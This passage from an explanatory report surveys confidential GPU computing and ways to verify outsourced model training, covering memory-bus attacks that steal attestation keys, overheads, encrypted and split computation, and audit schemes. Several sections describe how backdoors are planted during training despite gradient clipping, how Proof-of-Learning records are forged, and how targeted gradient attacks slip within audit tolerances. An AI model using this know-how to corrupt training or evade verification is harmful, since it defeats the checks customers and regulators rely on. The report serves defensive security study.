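| Battering RAM | DDR4 (older) | Under €50 | Reached protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
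| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 | Stole an Intel attestation key and took signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for GPU customers because it works on the processors that currently protect GPU jobs. It exploits the fact that these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address twice gives the same encrypted result. Someone watching the memory traffic can't read the values directly but can recognise one that has appeared before.

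Chuang and colleagues stole a signing key by observing encrypted data while the software produced a single signature. To sign a report, the software generates a secret number and processes it a few bits at a time, looking up an entry for each group of bits in a table it has just calculated. With four bits at a time, the table would have 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of every entry, then watched which ones the software read. This gave them the secret number, which anyone can use with the finished signature to calculate the signing key.

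With the key, they could sign false reports for software running without protection. They also presented an attestation report from a GPU in another computer as their own, and ran GPU jobs outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's check. As SecurityWeek explains, Nvidia's system depends on the protected virtual machine, so breaking the processor's attestation also breaks the GPU's. According to the forum post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes and WireTap takes under 45.

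Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

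This position is reasonable if the customer fears another tenant, an outside hacker or a remote administrator, because none of them can attach a circuit board to the server. It is much less reassuring if the customer fears the provider, which decides who can enter the building. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where researchers helped develop Battering RAM, names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware.

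The forum post makes the best case for relying on data-centre security anyway. Large clouds have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, so an attack would probably involve several people, any of whom might report it. A government could instead serve the provider with a secret legal order, without sending anyone to the building. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

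However, an attacker who steals a key from one processor can use it to sign false reports for other machines, so 15 minutes with a single server could be enough to make a group of unprotected servers in a job look safe.

Customers can reduce this risk by accepting only specific processors or by requiring proof that a machine is in a known data centre, and Chuang and colleagues recommend both. These measures protect against someone running a false server in a basement, but not against the owner of the data centre. The researchers summarise that "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

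### A later attack that needs only software

Shen and Qin's attack is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require physical access to the server. They attacked Milan, AMD's third generation of server processors and the first to support SEV-SNP. They assumed the attacker controls the host's software and firmware, as a provider does.

AMD had designed these processors so that stealing a key from old firmware would not help an attacker imitate new firmware. Each chip contains a secret root value and hashes it repeatedly to produce the signing key for each firmware version, with fewer hashes for newer versions. Someone who steals the key material for version 5 can hash it again to get the material for version 4, but can't feasibly reverse the hash to get the material for version 6.

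Shen and Qin managed to extract the root value. They first used a flaw that AMD had briefly disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then exploited the fact that AMD had protected sensitive parts of the chip's permanent memory against reading but not against writing. With the root value, an attacker can produce a valid signature for any firmware version, so a machine running old, vulnerable firmware can appear fully up to date.

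AMD acknowledged the attack on the security processor and published a security notice in May 2026. Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan processors, so a customer can avoid it by refusing to send keys to machines that use them.

### What providers offer at the end of 2026

Customers can rent protected GPUs from several providers, but mostly for jobs much smaller than training a large language model. Google Cloud supports protected virtual machines with Nvidia's H100, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which tested one with a single GPU. According to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, Google also made protection generally available in October 2026 on machines with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which it recommends for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft's Azure has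 offered protected Nvidia GPUs since around the start of 2025.

Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers can protect up to eight GPUs together. CoreWeave plans to offer this on servers with Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs, starting with some of its bare-metal machines. In its October announcement, CoreWeave said it "intends" to protect data in use, wording it did not apply to customer-held keys.

Protection can also cover a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single protected area. According to ServerNews, Google will be among the first clouds to offer rack-scale protection, on bare-metal racks with an earlier generation of Nvidia GPUs.

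A job with 10,000 GPUs would need 139 such racks. The customer would have to check each rack's attestation and encrypt the traffic between racks. CoreWeave encrypts data on its backbone network, which protects the data from outsiders but not from CoreWeave itself.

Google announced its first protected system with its own AI chips, the TPU 8tx, in November 2026. AMD, which supplies the processors, describes the system as suited to running models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026). TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that, according to Google's documentation, customers still couldn't attach TPUs to its protected virtual machines, so a customer should confirm that the system is available before planning a job around it.

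Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud, Lambda and Nebius among the clouds adopting Nvidia's protection. AWS isn't on that list, but its customers can instead rely on the design of its Nitro servers and its contractual promise that staff can't read data on a running machine.

### How much slower protected training is

Most published figures are for running finished models, where the slowdown can be small. Nvidia measured a 1.0% to 7.5% loss of output on an eight-GPU server running a large language model. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1.5% with four GPUs and 3% with eight when the software was well configured. A single GPU with unmodified software lost 35% to 39%, because protection forced the program to wait each time it copied a result out of the GPU. A software change reduced the loss to less than 1%.

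Protecting training adds more overhead because the GPUs exchange far more data. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their own models on eight B200 GPUs, with and without protection.

| Model | Ordinary step | Protected step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, only some used for each word | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

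The arithmetic was no slower, and the whole difference came from encrypting the data that GPUs sent one another. These are the most useful figures for a current server, but Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. They also measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

A 13% slowdown would add about 2.8 million GPU-hours to the 21.6-million-GPU-hour job described earlier, or $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The actual cost would probably be higher because that job spans more than a thousand servers.

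A university study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found much larger slowdowns. Protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019.

They trained a full copy of the model on each GPU and combined the gradients by passing them around a ring. Each exchange has one phase that adds up the gradients and another that distributes the totals. With n GPUs, each phase takes n − 1 transfers, and in every transfer a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. If a training step has k exchanges, each GPU therefore performs

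4 × k × (n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. An image model with 5 exchanges needed 60 of these operations on four GPUs, while GPT-2-XL, with 142 exchanges, needed 1,704.

Sending the gradients in larger pieces reduced the number of exchanges for GPT-2-XL to nine per step. The overhead of protecting each exchange was about 1.6 times as high, but the total overhead fell by about 90%. Training was still about three times slower than without protection.

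Lee and colleagues had to simulate part of the system because Nvidia had not yet released software for protected training across several GPUs. They wrote their own GPU encryption programs and compared them with a single protected H100, so they could not test the links between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid used Nvidia's built-in encryption for those links and trained models that did more computing between exchanges. Their overhead of 10% to 13% is a better guide to a modern eight-GPU server, while Lee and colleagues' results show how quickly overhead grows when GPUs exchange data often.

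Neither study measured training across several servers. Normally, a server's network card reads data directly from GPU memory. Nvidia's protected mode blocks this on the B200, so data sent between GPUs on different servers has to pass through both servers' processors. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second on the encrypted path between a processor and a GPU. Large training clusters often have network connections of 50 gigabytes a second for each GPU. At those speeds, sending 5 gigabytes between servers would take about 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1.

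A new hardware standard, TDISP, should allow protected machines to use GPUs and network cards directly, but the system that Asad and Grunseid tested in June 2026 did not yet support it. Protected mode also disables some tools for measuring GPU performance because they could leak information. This makes it harder to find out why a job is slow.

### Training on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption avoids trusting the hardware, because the provider trains on encrypted numbers and never has the key.

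A simplified scheme shows how this can work. The customer picks a secret number, say 100,003. To hide a value, it adds a random multiple of 100 as "noise" and a random multiple of the secret number:

3 → 3 + 100 + 5 × 100,003 = 500,118

4 → 4 + 200 + 7 × 100,003 = 700,225

The provider multiplies the two hidden values and returns 350,195,126,550. The customer divides this by 100,003 and keeps the remainder, 21,012. The last two digits are 12, which is 3 × 4. Encryption with numbers this small would be easy to crack, so real schemes use far larger ones.

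The main problem is that the noise grows with each multiplication. In the example, the values with their noise were 103 and 204, and their product was 21,012. Multiplying by 103 again would give more than two million, which is larger than the secret number, so the remainder would no longer contain the right answer. A real system has to refresh the encrypted values before the noise gets too large, and each refresh takes a great deal of computing. Training needs many refreshes because every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, which creates a very long chain of multiplications.

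The comparison by Ghodsi and colleagues showed that even running a small trained model this way is slow. Training experiments have also mostly used small models, such as image classifiers.

### Splitting the data between providers

Secure multi-party computation splits each number between two or more providers so that none of them can read it alone. To hide the number 5, the customer can give 37 to one provider and −32 to the other. Each piece looks random, but together they add up to 5. To add two hidden numbers, each provider adds its own pieces.

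Multiplication needs an extra step. Suppose the providers want to multiply the hidden numbers x = 3 and y = 4. Beforehand, the customer chooses random masks, a = 10 and b = 20, and gives the providers pieces of a, b and their product, 200. The providers work together to reveal d = x − a = −7 and e = y − b = −16, which show nothing about x and y to anyone who doesn't know the masks. They can then use

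x·y = a·b + d·b + e·a + d·e = 200 − 140 − 160 + 112 = 12

Each provider calculates its own piece of this result, and neither learns that the answer is 12.

The calculations are simple, but the providers have to exchange a lot of data. Suppose two providers train a model with 8 billion weights, using 8 bytes for each hidden number. In every step, each provider sends the other its piece of every masked weight. This is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 51 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. Exchanging training data and gradients takes additional time. The providers need new masks at each step because reusing the old ones would reveal how the weights had changed. Other versions of the method send less data. Operations such as checking whether a number is above zero need several rounds of messages because no provider can see the number.

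The method also depends on the providers not working together. If two of them combine their pieces, they can read everything, so renting both pieces from the same cloud would provide little protection. Choosing providers in different countries would make it harder for one government to obtain both pieces, but the longer distance would slow every round of messages. A provider could also change its pieces to corrupt the result. Stronger versions of the method detect this, but they need even more computing and communication.

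## Checking that training was done as ordered

A customer who suspects the provider of cheating needs to recheck part of the job independently or demand a proof. Either is worthwhile only if it costs much less than retraining the model. The methods differ in how much of the customer's data and weights an auditor has to see.

### A quick check of a matrix product

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check a matrix product. Suppose a provider multiplies A by B and returns C. The customer picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether

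A(Br) = Cr

If C is correct, the two sides match for every r. With the matrices from the earlier checksum example and r = (1, 2):

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

Br = (5 × 1 + 6 × 2, 7 × 1 + 8 × 2) = (17, 23)

A(Br) = (1 × 17 + 2 × 23, 3 × 17 + 4 × 23) = (63, 143)

Cr = (19 × 1 + 22 × 2, 43 × 1 + 50 × 2) = (63, 143)

If the provider had returned 58 instead of 50, Cr would be (63, 159) and the check would fail. But with r = (1, 0), the check would pass despite the error. Both sides would equal (19, 43), because the zero cancels the second column of C, where the error is.

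The customer therefore chooses r at random, after the provider has returned C. If each number in r comes from 1,000 possible values, a wrong C has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Repeating the check with a second random r reduces this to at most one in a million.

The earlier checksum is the same test with r fixed at (1, 1), so a provider could pass it with a wrong result by adding 5 to one number in a row and subtracting 5 from the other. The second row of C would become 48 and 45, which still add up to 93. With r = (1, 2), the customer would get 138 instead of 143.

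Like the checksum, the check takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, it takes three million multiplications (3 × 1,000²) instead of a billion. GPUs round their results, so a checker has to either convert the numbers to whole numbers first or accept small differences.

Slalom, a 2018 system by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, used this check to run models that were already trained. A trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's processor sent the large multiplications to an untrusted GPU, checked the answers and did the remaining calculations itself. For standard image classifiers, this was 6 to 20 times as fast as running the whole model inside the TEE.

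Slalom could also hide the inputs from the GPU by adding random masks. If the weight is 3, the input is 4 and the mask is 10, the GPU calculates 3 × 14 = 42. The TEE then subtracts 3 × 10 = 30 to get 12. The TEE has to calculate the 30 in advance for each mask. With masking, Slalom was only 4 to 11 times as fast as the TEE alone, and the GPU could still read the weights.

This approach doesn't work well for training. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues point out that the weights change at every step, so the TEE can't prepare anything in advance.

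### Rechecking random steps inside a TEE

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues designed GOAT for training. Its TEE sets the starting weights and chooses the examples in each batch, so the provider can't pick convenient ones. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes and returns the gradients. The TEE then clips the gradients, cutting any value outside a narrow range back to the edge of that range, and updates the weights.

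The TEE also picks random steps to recompute. It saves the data it needs and recomputes the steps later, so the GPU doesn't have to wait. If a check fails, the TEE does not sign the finished model. Otherwise it signs a message containing hashes of the weights and the dataset, which anyone who uses the model can verify.

The necessary amount of rechecking depends on how many steps an attacker has to corrupt. If the TEE rechecks each step with probability p, an attacker who corrupts k steps escapes with probability (1 − p)^k. For a 99.9% chance of detection, the TEE needs

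p = 1 − 0.001^(1/k)

| Steps the attacker must corrupt | Share of steps to recheck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

If a single corrupted step were enough for an attack to succeed, the TEE would have to repeat almost the whole job to catch it reliably. Clipping forces the attacker to corrupt many steps. In one set of GOAT tests, the TEE clipped each gradient to at most 0.0005 and the learning rate was 0.1. Without momentum, one step could then move a weight by at most 0.00005, so moving it by 0.01 would take at least 200 steps. The real limit was looser because these tests used momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates.

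Gradient clipping slows a backdoor attack but doesn't prevent it. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues planted backdoors that worked on at least 85% of triggered images while the models kept at least 90% accuracy on ordinary ones. Their attacker poisoned batches until the backdoor worked, returned to honest training, and started again if the backdoor faded. Attacks that began very early faded quickly. Attacks near the end were also weak because the learning rate had fallen, and attacks at randomly scattered steps failed completely. With a suitable learning rate, clipping barely affected the accuracy of models trained without an attacker.

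GOAT was 2 to 20 times as fast as a system that verified every step in the TEE. Most of the gain came from rechecking only one step in ten. Freivalds' check made the TEE's work about 2.2 times as fast for the VGG family of image classifiers, but only 1.2 times as fast for the ResNet family.

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues calculated that rechecking 10% of steps would almost certainly catch an attacker who corrupted five steps in every 100,000. By their formula, that near-certainty requires a job of about 1.4 million steps, with about 70 corrupted. In a job of 100,000 steps with five corrupted, the same rate would catch the attacker only 41% of the time.

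The speed-up also compares GOAT with training in a TEE, not with ordinary training on a GPU. If the TEE were 100 times slower than the GPU, rechecking 10% of the steps would take ten times as long as training on the GPU. The tests used small image classifiers, whereas a large model's weights can fill 800 gigabytes. The GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, and the TEE was an early type that slowed down when a program needed more than about 92 megabytes.

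GOAT doesn't hide the data or weights from the provider. A customer who can rent a GPU with its own TEE can now run the whole job inside it, so GOAT's design is mainly useful where such GPUs aren't available.

### Why two honest runs differ

An auditor could instead repeat part of the job on another machine, but rounding can make two honest machines disagree if they add numbers in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps three digits:

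(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

GPUs add many numbers at once, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the timing. The order can slightly change the result, and these small differences can grow from step to step.

One solution is to fix the order of every operation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a language model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. The overhead is much higher when GPUs share the work of a single layer, because the available settings for fixing the order of exchanges between them reduce bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Getting identical results from different manufacturers' chips is harder still, as the slowdowns in CertiSum showed.

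The alternative is to accept any result that is close enough, but this gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat.

### Replaying the job from checkpoints

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning in 2021 so that a developer could show that it had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer records regular checkpoints, the order of the training examples and the settings. A provider could keep the same records for a customer. An auditor would then load one checkpoint, repeat the steps up to the next one, and accept the provider's version if the two sets of weights are within a chosen distance of each other.

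In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues forged these records. They started with a finished model and made up a series of checkpoints leading to it. They then altered the training examples slightly, so that a training step from each false checkpoint landed close enough to the next. This took much less computing than real training.

In 2023, Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the inventors of Proof-of-Learning, found forgeries that took less computation. In one, the forger could compute the largest updates honestly and make up the rest, because the auditor replayed only the largest. Choosing steps at random fixes this, but the auditor still has to decide how much difference to accept between the replayed and recorded results.

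Su and colleagues, who developed OVIG, measured how much an attacker can do within that tolerance. Their gradient attack pushed a model towards 100 chosen wrong answers, making each change as large as the check allowed. Their version of Proof-of-Learning measured the straight-line distance between weights. The table gives the share of the 100 answers that the attacker changed.

| Steps between checkpoints | BERT (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet (image classifier) |
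|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Results from honest machines differ more when the intervals between saved checkpoints are longer, so the auditor has to accept larger differences, which the attacker can exploit. Shorter intervals need more storage. In a million-step job that trains only 24.9 million weights, saving them after every step would take about 100 terabytes.

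The auditor must also see the weights at both ends of an interval, the training examples used between them, and the code. Proof-of-Learning therefore exposes the same secrets to the auditor as to the provider, but only for the intervals the auditor checks.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG is a newer form of replay for customers who distrust their fine-tuning provider. It calculates gradients on the same batch with the provider's checkpoint and the auditor's version, then compares the gradients rather than the weights.

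It also avoids reducing the difference to one distance. Suppose two honest runs differ by 0.001 in each of a million numbers. The straight-line distance is

√(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1

An attacker who changes only one number, by 1, produces the same distance. OVIG therefore ranks all the differences by size and sets a separate limit at each of more than 20 points in the ranking, including the largest. In this example, the attacker's change would be 1,000 times the largest honest difference.

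To set the limits, the customer or a third party briefly runs honest training on several types of GPU and records how much the results differ. Su and colleagues used ten types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and multiplied the recorded differences by three. After training, the provider publishes hashes of its checkpoints on a blockchain so it can't change them later. The system then picks random intervals for a committee to replay, and a majority of the committee decides whether the provider passes. If the provider fails, it loses its payment and some or all of a deposit.

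OVIG caught every attack in the intervals it checked. The provider's shortcuts included using only nine-tenths of each batch, reusing old gradients, secretly computing at lower precision and altering the inputs. These typically produced differences about 700 to 2 million times the limit. The targeted attack changed 86% to 100% of the chosen answers without restrictions, but none when its changes had to stay within OVIG's limits. Honest work failed the check up to 1.1% of the time when Su and colleagues reused limits set with a different dataset.

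These results don't cover intervals that the committee doesn't check. OVIG's 14.3% overhead is for a committee that checks 25 of 500 intervals, each 2,000 steps long. A provider that corrupts one interval would escape detection 95% of the time, and one that corrupts ten would escape about 60% of the time. Corrupting so few intervals may be enough for a targeted attack. In another experiment, Su and colleagues changed each chosen answer by manipulating 100 steps of a 10,000-step job.

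The deposit is meant to make up for this. If p is the chance of catching the provider and f is the chance of rejecting an honest one, cheating doesn't pay when

deposit > (computing cost saved + (1 − p) × gain from cheating) / (p − f) − payment for the job

In Su and colleagues' example, which checks 5% of the intervals, a deposit of $493 is enough. But if a provider could earn $1 million from a backdoor that needs only one corrupted interval, the deposit would have to be about $21 million, with p at 5% and f at 0.5%. OVIG is therefore better at deterring shortcuts than sabotage.

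OVIG was also tested on fairly small jobs. The cost estimate is for training 24.9 million of a model's 4 billion weights, though honest runs stayed within the limits when Su and colleagues trained about a billion. OVIG suits customers whose data is already public, since the committee needs to see it.

### Fingerprinting every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to reduce how much the auditor sees. They focus on a developer who lies about how it trained a model, for instance by secretly including test questions in the training data. The records used to check the developer could also be evidence about a provider.

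Their software fingerprints the weights at every step by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashing the result, a method similar to Freivalds' check. If the weights are [1 2; 3 4] and the narrow matrix is the column (1, 2), the product is (5, 11). Changing the 4 to 4.1 makes the product (5, 11.2). An attacker could look for changes that leave the product the same, but Liu and Sharma proved that such changes can't be limited to a few weights.

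Each record also contains a hash of the batch and is linked to the previous record, so nobody can replace one in the middle without detection. To check that the recorded updates follow the declared training program, the software reruns a random 1% of the steps.

In tests on two GPUs with models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. The system almost always detected when the researchers had added, removed or swapped enough training data to poison a model. It also detected every attempt they made to change a finished model without changing its fingerprint.

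If 1% of training steps are repeated as a check, an attacker who alters 100 steps would escape detection about 37% of the time. Altering 460 would reduce this to about 1%.

The auditor needs the starting weights and the chain of records, but the developer can keep its training method secret. An auditor who also has the finished model can check for undeclared data. To check a claim that the developer left out particular material, the auditor needs the training data too.

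Training Witnesses relies on software that runs on the suspect's own computer. Liu and Sharma deliberately made part of its code hard to read, and assume that an attacker can't copy, forge or alter it. They consider an attacker who controls the training program, its memory and its storage, but has only an ordinary user's access. A cloud provider also controls the layers underneath, which makes the assumption much riskier for a customer who rents GPUs. Running the software inside a TEE would make the assumption safer.

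### Testing whether training finished

A customer who only wants to catch a provider that stops early can hide examples with random labels in the training data, such as pictures of cats labelled as trucks. Learning one ordinary example helps a model learn others that share its patterns, but the model has to memorise each randomly labelled example, which takes longer. If the finished model reproduces the random labels, it has probably been trained long enough.

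If the customer adds 1,000 such pictures with ten possible labels, a model that never learned them would match about 100 labels by chance, and would match 150 or more less than once in a million tries. The customer can therefore set a pass mark that guessing almost never reaches. In tests of this approach, models that passed had reached at least 96% of their best performance, and the additional task reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

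This test doesn't expose the data to anyone new, because the customer only has to query the finished model. But a provider that worked out which labels were random could train on those examples and skip much of the real work. A model with a backdoor could also pass the test.

VeriDL, the system by Dong and colleagues, uses a cryptographic proof to check whether the provider stopped training early. The provider reports the model's loss at the end of training and again after one more round. If the loss has barely changed, the model has finished learning. The proof shows that the provider calculated both values from the customer's dataset, which the customer signed before uploading it. The prototype handles only simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The test is also a poor fit for large language models, because developers usually stop training them after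 a planned amount of computing, while the loss is still falling.

VeriDL is designed to keep the data from the auditor, who sees each value x only as g^x, where g is a public number in a special arithmetic system. Recovering x is infeasible if it is large and random, but many real values aren't. If x is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 255, the auditor can calculate all 256 possible results and look for the match. A patient's age can be recovered the same way.

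### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover every calculation in a training step. Most such proofs for large models use a method called sumcheck, which lets an auditor confirm a long sum without adding it up.

Suppose a provider claims that 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. These are the values of f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y when x and y are each 0 or 1. The check takes two rounds:

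1. The provider adds up the two values of y and sends what is left as a formula, g(x) = 4 + 2x. The auditor confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10, then picks a random x, say 5. The new claim is g(5) = 14.
2. The provider sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 8 − 2y. The auditor confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 6 = 14, then picks a random y, say 3, which gives h(3) = 2.

Finally, the auditor checks that f(5, 3) is also 2. If the provider had claimed that the sum was 11, it would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x from a very large range, and the error would carry through to the last check. Doubling the number of terms adds one round, so a sum of about a billion terms needs 30 rounds.

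Every number in a matrix product is a sum of this kind. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights and data without revealing them. It later uses the commitment to prove the single value needed for the last check. For functions that are hard to express as sums, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Random masks keep the messages from revealing the hidden numbers.

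According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Garg and colleagues first defined zero-knowledge proofs of training, and a later system, Kaizen, made it more practical to combine the proofs of many steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the more recent systems. The table adds figures for Kaizen from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and for zkDL from Liu and Sharma. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

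| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| zkDL | One full training step | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| VFT | One LoRA fine-tuning step | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriDP | That a step limited each example's influence and added the promised noise | Up to 11.2 million weights | 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per example |

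LoRA is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, proves that the forward pass, backward pass and parameter update were computed correctly. The proof hides the model and the training data from the auditor, but the provider can still see both.

Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At 249 seconds of proving per step, a 10,000-step job that ran in about 40 minutes would take 29 days to prove on one GPU. Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and a few seconds for most systems.

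Proofs are slow partly because they have to account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, the proving software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one GPU only because it handles one layer at a time. The proofs also use whole numbers of up to 256 bits, while GPUs are built for much shorter ones.

Proving only some of the training steps takes less computation. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) does this for six simpler types of machine learning, including small neural networks. The provider commits to its results before it learns which steps the customer will ask about. The commitments also link the steps together, so the provider can't start from made-up weights and compute only the requested step correctly. Proving a sample of steps still has the same weakness as repeating a sample. VeriML also withholds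 the finished model until the customer pays.

Existing proofs also use whole-number versions of the model, while GPUs round as they go. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this mismatch acceptable for proofs about running a finished model but not for training, where the aim is to show that the GPUs performed a particular series of operations.

### Proving the result but not the training

Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove only how well the finished model scores, which avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor picks test passages, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then runs the model on the passages and proves its score. For a model with 13 billion weights, this took 131 seconds for the operations covered so far, and the time doesn't depend on the length of the training. The auditor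 sees neither the weights nor the training data.

This is useful for a regulator who isn't allowed to see a model. It does little for a customer who rented GPUs and received the weights, because they can run the test themselves. It also shows nothing about how the provider trained the model and, like any accuracy test, can miss a backdoor.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

No existing system proves the full training of a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that current methods would require about 500,000 times as much computation. They propose a design that they think would add 2% to 10% to the trainer's costs.

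In one design, the trainer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and the model's structure before training. During the run, its GPUs also hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at each step. The auditor's device on the network hashes the messages between servers, so the trainer can't invent a run that never happened. The auditor then picks steps to check. The trainer reruns them on its GPUs and proves, using the same rounding as the GPUs, that a random sample of the calculations matches the hashes.

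Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a prototype would take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each word. It also requires bit-for-bit identical results, which accounts for most of the expected cost.

This method is meant to let regulators check what AI developers do, but a customer could also use it to check a provider. The auditor would see hashes and proofs but not the weights or data, which the provider would still see because it trains the model. The provider would also have to let the auditor install equipment in its data centre.
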